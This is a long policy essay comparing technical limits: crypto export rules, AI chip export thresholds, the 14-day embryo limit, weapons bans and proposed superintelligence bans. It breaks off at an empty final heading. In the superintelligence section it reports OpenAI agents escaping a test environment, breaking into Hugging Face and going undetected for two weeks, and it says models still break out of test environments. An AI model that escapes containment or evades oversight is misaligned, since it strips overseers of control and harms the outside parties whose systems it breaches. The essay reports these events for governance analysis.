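The government loosened the limit on key length in steps. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 the government dropped the limit for most products.

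By then the limit was also very easy to evade. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that foreigners could get past the simple location checks on download sites or use free software written abroad. RSA Security, an American company, eventually hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

Many web servers still supported weak export keys after the export limit ended. Netscape had designed its web security system so that a browser and a server could agree on the strongest encryption both supported, which let American servers work with foreign browsers limited to export strength. In March 2015 researchers showed how to exploit the old option with an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server changed the browser's request for normal RSA into a request for the export version. The server sent back a 512-bit key, and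 a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had not asked for one. The attacker could then factor the key and read and alter everything that followed.

Factoring one key took the researchers about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing. That is too slow to do during a single web visit, but much server software kept using the same export key until it was restarted, so factoring that key once exposed every vulnerable visitor. More than a third of 14 million sites still supported these keys, including the NSA's website.

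Another attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, so it needed no browser bug. It targeted a different method of agreeing on a secret, for which most of the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of calculations for each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. In early 2015, 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Threatpost counted three such attacks on leftover export encryption in a year.

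Green concludes that deliberately weakened encryption is never worth having. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because FREAK also depended on a programming mistake and all these attacks required the attacker to intercept traffic. But neither FREAK nor Logjam would have worked if server operators had removed the 512-bit option when the rules changed fifteen years earlier. After governments repeal a limit, they can't easily remove the products that companies built to comply with it.

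### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips that train and run large AI models. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the company's main AI chip, met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

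Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links, and then did the same with its newer H100.

| Chip | Processing performance | Links, gigabytes per second | Memory, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

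The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing performance but was still legal, because the rule restricted only chips that exceeded both thresholds. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly make up for them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It had designed the model so that each piece of text needed fewer transfers between machines, and it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

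The October 2023 rule dropped the link speed criterion and restricted any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, which stopped sales of both the A800 and the H800. It also introduced performance density, the processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a buyer might have combined many small, efficient chips that were each below 4,800, as others had once linked desktop computers. A chip with a performance of 1,600 or more came under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. Chips with lower combinations of performance and density also needed a licence or a notification, starting at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

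The H20 fits just inside these limits. Its performance of about 2,370 is roughly 1 per cent below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. It has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but it has the same fast links and quicker memory than the H100, neither of which the rule limited. This makes it poor at training a large model but good at running one. A model has to read a lot of stored data to write each word, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. As more of the demand for chips came from running models, a limit designed mainly around training covered less of what Chinese companies wanted.

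In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and extended the requirement to other chips with similar memory or link speeds. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules much further, making chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second eligible for case-by-case review. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for these chips. The H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8 terabytes per second, does not. The older thresholds still determined which chips needed a licence, but officials would now grant one more readily.

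The change partly repeats the history of the supercomputer limits. Supporters of more sales argued that China was learning to make its own chips, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has a processing performance of roughly 12,000, well over the limit of 4,800. But Huawei could make far fewer chips than Nvidia, so a Chinese company that wanted very large numbers of advanced chips in 2026 still had reason to want Nvidia's. In 2000, by contrast, the parts for a cluster were on sale almost everywhere.

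### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At about that age the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. After that, an embryo normally cannot split into twins, so some people regard this as the point at which an individual begins. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines. British law assumes that the streak has appeared by day 14, so an inspector only has to count days.

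For three decades the 14-day limit forbade almost nothing that researchers could do, because they could not keep embryos alive in a dish for much longer than a week. Their perfect compliance in those years is no more evidence of restraint than compliance with a ban on 500-megaton bombs would be. In May 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. They stopped because of the limit, which was binding for the first time.

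Pressure to relax the 14-day limit followed quickly. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It recommended a public debate in each country and, where the law allowed such research, a special review of each project, but it set no new limit. National laws did not change, so a British researcher who grew an embryo to day 15 would still have committed a crime.

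Others want a new fixed limit. The Dutch health council recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure in 2024. Supporters argue that many organs begin to form and some serious defects arise in the third and fourth weeks, and that researchers can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Critics reply that a limit hardly restrains research if it moves as soon as scientists can reach it. They have a point, since the moral reasons for choosing 14 days were the same in 2021 as in 1984. However, the limit prevented almost no research in 1984, which is no longer true, and a compromise can reasonably depend on both the moral reasons and the research lost.

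Stem-cell embryo models raise a different problem, because their age in days is a poor guide to how far they have developed. Researchers make these structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and they can organise themselves much as an embryo does. In September 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. Counting days works for embryos because they all start at fertilisation and develop at similar speeds, but the models can start at a later stage.

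British law generally does not treat stem-cell-based embryo models as embryos. A voluntary British code of 2024 forbids placing a model in a womb but lets a review committee decide how long each experiment can run. Australia's regulator decided that some models count as embryos, which brought them under the 14-day limit. No current model is known to be able to develop into a baby, so the Australian approach may block fairly harmless work. The British approach depends on the committees noticing if a model becomes able to do so.

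### Keeping a number up to date

The simplest remedy is to revise the number on a schedule. American law made this slow for computers. New thresholds could at first take effect only six months after the president reported to Congress, a wait later cut to 60 days. If chips double in speed every 18 months, they become about a quarter faster during a six-month wait. A faster schedule keeps the threshold closer to current technology but leaves officials less time for their own analysis, so they rely more on manufacturers, who know most about coming products and want a higher limit. Frequent changes also strain agreements with other countries. The United States raised its threshold to 190,000 without the consent of its Wassenaar partners, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make later agreements harder to reach.

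Revision is even riskier for a limit that settles a moral argument. If Parliament had to reconsider the 14-day limit every five years, both sides would have a regular chance to undo the compromise.

Governments can avoid constant revision by using a relative threshold, which moves as technology advances. A rule might cover the 100 fastest computers in the world, or any chip less than two generations old. The United States long followed something like this with China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that it had tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" and now wanted as large a lead as possible. A relative threshold can preserve a lead, but it can't keep anyone below a fixed level of danger. If a weapon simulation needs 20,000 MTOPS, machines that can run it will eventually fall outside the top 100, and the rule will no longer cover them even if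 the simulation is still dangerous. The same objection applies to relative thresholds for AI training. Someone also has to keep a reliable list of the fastest machines, including secret ones, and a manufacturer may not know while designing a product whether it will be legal to export.

Adding parameters makes substitution harder, but how much harder depends on how the rule combines them. If a product must exceed every threshold before the rule applies, as in October 2022, a designer can avoid the rule by reducing whichever feature customers will miss least. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, the designer has to keep every feature within its limit, but the rule also covers more harmless products. The limit of 4,800 covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

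More parameters also mean more to define and measure. The American government considered adding memory and connection speeds to its computer formula before 2006, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said every alternative raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The government chose a simpler measure that included neither speed. The chip rule of October 2023 also left out both speeds, and Nvidia kept them high in the H20.

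The last option is to let a regulator decide. Officials can then act against a product that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip still enabled AI, she would control it the next day. But the government took until April 2025 to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the published rule. Nvidia then wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it a share of the revenue. Companies can plan around a published number even if it is wrong, but they have more to gain from lobbying when officials decide case by case.

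## What comparisons of past bans and limits show

A single case such as the torpedo boat Tomozuru can show how a limit fails, but not how often similar limits fail. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of weapons bans and limits to see what the lasting ones share. They mostly rely on historical judgement rather than statistics. They also use many of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different ones.

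### Total bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth cover the widest range of cases, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the New START limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. They count a measure as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, whatever its legal status. In their account, governments have to want the restraint, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. The restraint also has to be workable, so the limit must be clear, armed forces must be able to obey it, and rivals must be able to see that they do. It helps if few countries have to agree.

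They find that total bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Their summary table classes three sets of rules as regulating a weapon's use. It rates the rules on submarines and landmines as failures and those on incendiary weapons as having mixed results. Some of the table's ratings are debatable. It counts the Hague ban on poison as a success and the Hague declaration on gas shells as a failure, although the gas attacks of the First World War arguably broke both.

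The submarine rules came from older naval law. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to stop and search it and see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. German captains mostly complied at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and told their captains to open fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing their ships. Germany announced in February 1915 that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It held back for a time after American protests, then gave up restraint in January 1917.

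Governments wrote the same rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow them, but he relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Restraint in bombing cities lasted a little longer. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the Hague rules of 1907 protected only "undefended" cities. Hitler at first allowed attacks only on military targets in Britain, which could hit back. Britain also aimed at military targets, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding towns. On 24 August 1940 German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler answered with the Blitz, and neither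 side returned to restraint.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas against each other, which makes this an unusually good comparison. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to the form of the limit. Leaders could keep gas in central stores, so using it would have taken a deliberate decision, while bombers were already flying near places they were not supposed to hit. They add that usefulness can't explain the difference, because bombing cities achieved little.

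I find that only half convincing, because governments act on what they expect a weapon to do. Before the war, the head of the Royal Air Force claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, while armies no longer expected gas to win a war.

A total ban on submarines might have worked better than the rules on their use, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, but governments could not agree on one. Russia proposed a ban in 1899 and Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but other powers refused both times.

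The finding about simple bans has exceptions. Parties to the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 promise never to use these weapons "under any circumstances", but the definitions contain complicated exemptions. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters smaller explosives. The 2008 treaty exempts one with fewer than ten of them if each weighs more than 4 kg, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure that the definition excluded an artillery shell it owned. The drafters kept the public appeal of a total ban while agreeing to allow some cluster munitions.

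The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, are another exception. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the treaties' complicated limits often worked, but point out that the treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

For weapons that do not yet exist, Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to ban an intended use instead of technical features, which nobody can predict. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, sets no limit on a laser's power. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, by contrast, banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Technology made this threshold obsolete, though armies have kept to the spirit of the ban. Banning a purpose also has risks, as the dispute over the words "sole object" in the 1899 gas declaration showed.

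Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a total ban on military AI could work. They think "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states promising "no industrialization" in war, and have more hope for limits on particular military uses.

### Fourteen factors

Two legal scholars have listed what makes states more willing to restrict a weapon. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six features that matter:

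- how effective it is
- how new it is
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether field hospitals can treat the wounds
- how much it threatens the existing military or social order
- how notorious it is

Crootof (2015) names eight conditions that help a ban succeed:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it strikes indiscriminately
- it is not very effective
- armies can achieve the same end by other means
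- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules already restrict the weapon
- the public and campaign groups are concerned
- enough states support the ban, including those that have the weapon

Watts's point about hospitals helps explain why states readily banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Effectiveness helps explain why they kept incendiary weapons despite the terrible burns these cause, since few other weapons can reach soldiers in bunkers as well. Crootof thinks an argument about unnecessary suffering has little effect by itself, since campaigners make it about almost every weapon they want to ban. She also says her list is incomplete and that she has not weighed the factors against each other, so nobody can add them up to make a forecast.

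Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, used the features he identified to judge that states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty on such weapons in the immediate future. They have not accepted one in the ten years since, but most proposed weapons treaties fail, so this was a fairly safe prediction.

Only one of the fourteen factors concerns how governments draft the rule. Crootof's preference for narrow bans is compatible with the preference for total ones, because a government can define a weapon narrowly and then forbid its use in all circumstances, as the laser protocol does. The submarine rules covered every submarine but allowed attacks without warning on only some ships.

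*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues that regulating these weapons would probably be more effective than banning them, drawing partly on the revised landmine rules of 1996. The United States, Russia and China accepted those rules but stayed out of the 1997 landmine ban. Scharre and Lamberth call the regulation of landmines a miserable failure, but much of their evidence is about mines laid before the 1996 revision. A loose rule might do more good than a strict one if the main military powers accept only the loose one, but counting signatures can't show whether the 1996 rules or the 1997 ban did more good.

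### Seeing whether others comply

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate modern armament technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need close access to detect cheating when the two uses look alike, but that access may expose other secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals too much.

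A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, and a rival can count battleships without entering the dockyard. A fast computer may run weather forecasts or weapon simulations, and an inspector checking which it runs would also see a lot of other information. Vaynman and Volpe report strong support for their theory, but they had to use judgement to rate the technologies.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups, according to whether an independent body verifies compliance, states only report on themselves, states can only raise concerns with each other, or there is no oversight. The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The analysis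 came out of a two-day research event, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Comparisons of past bans and limits also do not show that verification makes agreements last. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has no inspectors and is still in force, while the INF Treaty had intrusive inspections and has ended. Governments insist on inspectors when they expect cheating, so the verified agreements may have been more likely to fail from the start.

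There is better evidence that states respond to violations they can see. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

### Two numbers that governments kept

New START suggests that simple bans are not the only limits that can last. The treaty entered into force in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to get below three ceilings.

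| | Ceiling | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

Both countries met the deadline. Russia started below two of the ceilings, but its deployed warheads rose to 1,796 in 2016 and then fell below the ceiling of 1,550 by the deadline, which suggests that this ceiling restrained it.

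Both sides also used the details to their advantage. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many. The United States reached the ceiling of 800 partly by disabling four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, and Russia complained that the Americans could reverse the change. Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that fell outside the treaty's categories.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. American officials could no longer confirm this, and thought Russia might at times have slightly exceeded the warhead limit. The treaty still remained in force until it expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues note that nothing has replaced it.

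Iran's limit was on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent and a bomb typically uses about 90. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran agreed not to go above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. That sounds very far from 90, but most of the work comes early, when the unwanted atoms outnumber the useful ones by about 140 to 1. By 3.67 per cent the ratio is down to 26 to 1. If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent in its waste, the standard formula for enrichment work gives these shares:

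| Enriched to | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

The percentage alone would therefore have been a weak proxy for how close Iran was to a bomb. The deal also capped the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure, producing enough material for one bomb would have taken roughly 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. Iran had to meet both limits, so it could not trade one for the other as a missile maker trades payload for range.

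The limit constrained Iran, which had been enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent until January 2014. The agency's inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran kept to it, but Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and sent the excess abroad.

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limit for another year, then exceeded it in July 2019 and reached 60 per cent in April 2021. Iran announced what it was doing rather than trying to get around the limit on a technicality. The limit had held for three and a half years, and Iran broke it after losing much of what it had received in exchange.

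### Did the ban hold, or did nobody want the weapon?

In 1928 M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, wrote that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Watts suspects that chemical and biological weapons were banned as much for their limited usefulness as for the suffering they cause. If so, comparing bans with limits can easily mislead, because a ban may succeed only because states had little use for the weapon.

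Suppose that 90 per cent of restraints on weapons of little value survive, while only 30 per cent of restraints on valuable weapons do, whatever form the restraint takes. Suppose too that governments usually ban weapons of little value but only limit valuable ones.

| | On weapons of little value | On valuable weapons | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 total bans | 30 | 10 | 30 (75 per cent) |
| 40 numerical limits | 10 | 30 | 18 (45 per cent) |

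In this example the form of restraint makes no difference, but a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that bans work much better.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare bans and limits on weapons of similar value. They would have to judge that value from budgets and war plans written before the negotiations, since a banned weapon may later look useless partly because nobody developed it. Scharre and Lamberth's table lists the motive and outcome of each measure but not the weapon's value, so readers cannot use it to make this comparison.

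Researchers could also study cases where the rule stays the same but the weapon's value changes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, and mines had become much more useful to them. The treaty's clear and total ban did not keep them in once they wanted mines, although most other parties stayed under the same wording.

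Expanding bullets are harder to reconcile with the view that only usefulness matters. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, but armies have largely kept to the 1899 ban. An ordinary bullet usually puts a soldier out of action anyway, so armies may lose less from the ban than police forces would. To test this, researchers would need records of what armies thought they were giving up.

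## Banning superintelligence

Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. No company claims to have succeeded, but in September 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban it. Like the ban on blinding lasers, this ban would come before anyone depended on the technology. But these companies want superintelligence far more than armies ever wanted the lasers.

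### Three proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The statement had no legal force, but the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders to stop construction of new data centres, cites it among its findings.

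On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, announced a bill aimed at superintelligence itself. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system, and would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

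The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, and both the Senate and House versions were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders intends to revive the legislation then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the legislation's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could veto it.

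The campaign group ControlAI, which also advised on the American bill, drafted the British one with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September. He called it the first bill in any G7 parliament to aim at banning superintelligence, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law. The Commons had scheduled the bill's first main debate for 13 November. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a different MP's debate as the first on the subject, which suggests that Sobel's bill had still not been debated.

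### Four definitions and one model

The American sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The later wording comes from their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks |
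| US summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| US release, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains; or AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
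| British bill | AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. If he was right, Astra matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the summary's definition covered a product that had just gone on sale. Even if he was wrong, the definition might still cover Astra, because current models already translate, program and answer exam questions better than most people. The 2025 statement sets a far higher bar, which Astra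 would not meet.

By 23 September, a system had to outperform people, not just match them, and "most domains" had replaced "a broad range". This test is stricter, but the release does not specify which domains count or which people the system is compared with. Suppose a regulator lists 40 kinds of mental work, and a model beats the average adult at 30 of them, a typical professional at 18 and the best expert at 3. The model is superintelligent if the regulator compares it with the average adult, but not if the regulator compares it with professionals or experts. If the regulator then splits programming, which the model does well, into six separate domains, the unchanged model beats professionals at 23 out of 45 and becomes illegal under that comparison too.

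The part of the American definition about disempowering humanity requires a different kind of evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 agents had exchanged messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The breach was serious but fell far short of overthrowing a government. The incident also leaves open whether a "system" is one copy of a model or a thousand copies working together, which could make a large difference to what it can do.

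The British definition does not mention human performance. An AI that surpassed every doctor and mathematician would be legal in Britain as long as it could not threaten the state, but the American bill would forbid it. A system that was good only at hacking might count as superintelligent in Britain, because "circumvent" is a much weaker word than "neutralise", and criminals often circumvent the police. The definition also does not require the AI to act on its own initiative, so it might cover a powerful tool in human hands. It probably does not cover Astra, though a prosecutor could point to what OpenAI's agents did in July. Much would depend on how a court read "serious damage" to national security.

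Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes this definition from the bill as Sobel introduced it. The definition is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's published draft.

### Banning the steps before it

A system that clearly met the British definition could defeat police sent to seize it. The law would therefore have to work before such a system existed, and most of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is about "precursors".

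Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and ministers would have to include computing power among them. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one received and, where known, the purpose. The draft sets no cap on how much a customer can receive.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions prescribed by ministers, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the skills during training. Deliberately trying to improve a precursor skill materially would be the same offence as developing superintelligence, punishable by up to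 life in prison. An improvement is "material" if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase, so the offence would depend heavily on tests of dangerous capabilities.

The draft also bans precursor accelerants, which are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. Ministers would have to list automated AI research as one, meaning research in which AI systems design and train other AI systems with little human direction. A company that pursued it could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

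A developer could not avoid conviction by showing that its work was meant to do good. The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention works the opposite way, allowing a factory to keep chlorine for peaceful purposes. The difference makes sense if a system's capabilities are dangerous regardless of what its maker intended. The drawback is that a company could be convicted for training a model to find security flaws on its own, even in order to repair them, because the training might improve the model's ability to hack.

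A company could get around the ban on automated research by employing someone to approve every stage without much thought, because the ban applies only if no human has specified or approved the work before each important stage. For precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under the draft. The draft has no such wording for research, although a court might infer it.

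For cases the rules had not foreseen, ministers could also order a developer to stop for up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. They could renew the order, and could issue it even if the developer had broken no rule.

The prohibition on superintelligence would restrict nobody for now, much like a ban on mirror cells, but the precursor rules would restrict people immediately. The American sponsors say AI systems can already automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar has said their bill targets this too, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The precursor rules are therefore likely to meet much more resistance than the prohibition they support.

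### The case for a ban

Supporters argue that a society that wrongly forgoes superintelligence loses some benefits but can change its mind later, whereas one that wrongly builds it may not get that chance. Some people who hold this view work at AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's models in line with their users' interests, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Nobody can check these personal judgements, but a ban could be justified even if the true probability were much lower.

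A ban on superintelligence also draws a moral line that is easy to explain and leaves ordinary AI alone. This makes it a more promising focal point than "no AI", because people could keep their translation software and medical tools. But it would spare products already on sale more than their successors. Leading models passed 10^25 operations around 2023, so the American pause would stop work on most of what the big laboratories were preparing next. The British precursor rules could also restrict models far from superintelligence.

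TechRadar raises the problem that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had become unacceptable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* repeats his argument. In Kaplow's terms, he is defending a standard, which suits conduct this rare. But courts apply standards after the conduct has occurred, when it may be too late, so Yampolskiy's two points are compatible only if regulators can act on early signs.

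Dangerous abilities may appear without early signs. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, when a banned system would already exist. The American bill would have the new agency monitor systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The British draft presumes that a developer ran a substantial risk if its work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Both approaches should work reasonably well if dangerous abilities grow gradually, but they would not help much if a single training run produced a large jump.

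### Prohibiting or pacing

A ban would also make it illegal for companies to pursue a goal they have announced to investors. Past restraints have tended to last longer when the restrained party gave up little, which counts against a ban's chances. Sanders's office answers that the companies have already accepted the principle. It quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

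Some company leaders now favour slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development (summarised in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). OpenAI has described raising the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. Under either plan, these companies could stay in business and eventually build superintelligence.

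The two camps disagree mainly about what should happen when nobody can show whether the next step is safe. A prohibition would stop development, while pacing would probably let it continue more slowly. The 2025 statement falls in between, because it would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas the American ban is permanent.

Those who prefer pacing can object that scientists will never reach a consensus about systems they are not allowed to build, since some safety methods may need testing on stronger models. Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from present models, which still break out of their test environments. Schelling's point about small retreats also supports a ban, because each new model is only a little stronger than the last, so a paced developer never reaches an obvious place to stop.

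### Governments that say no

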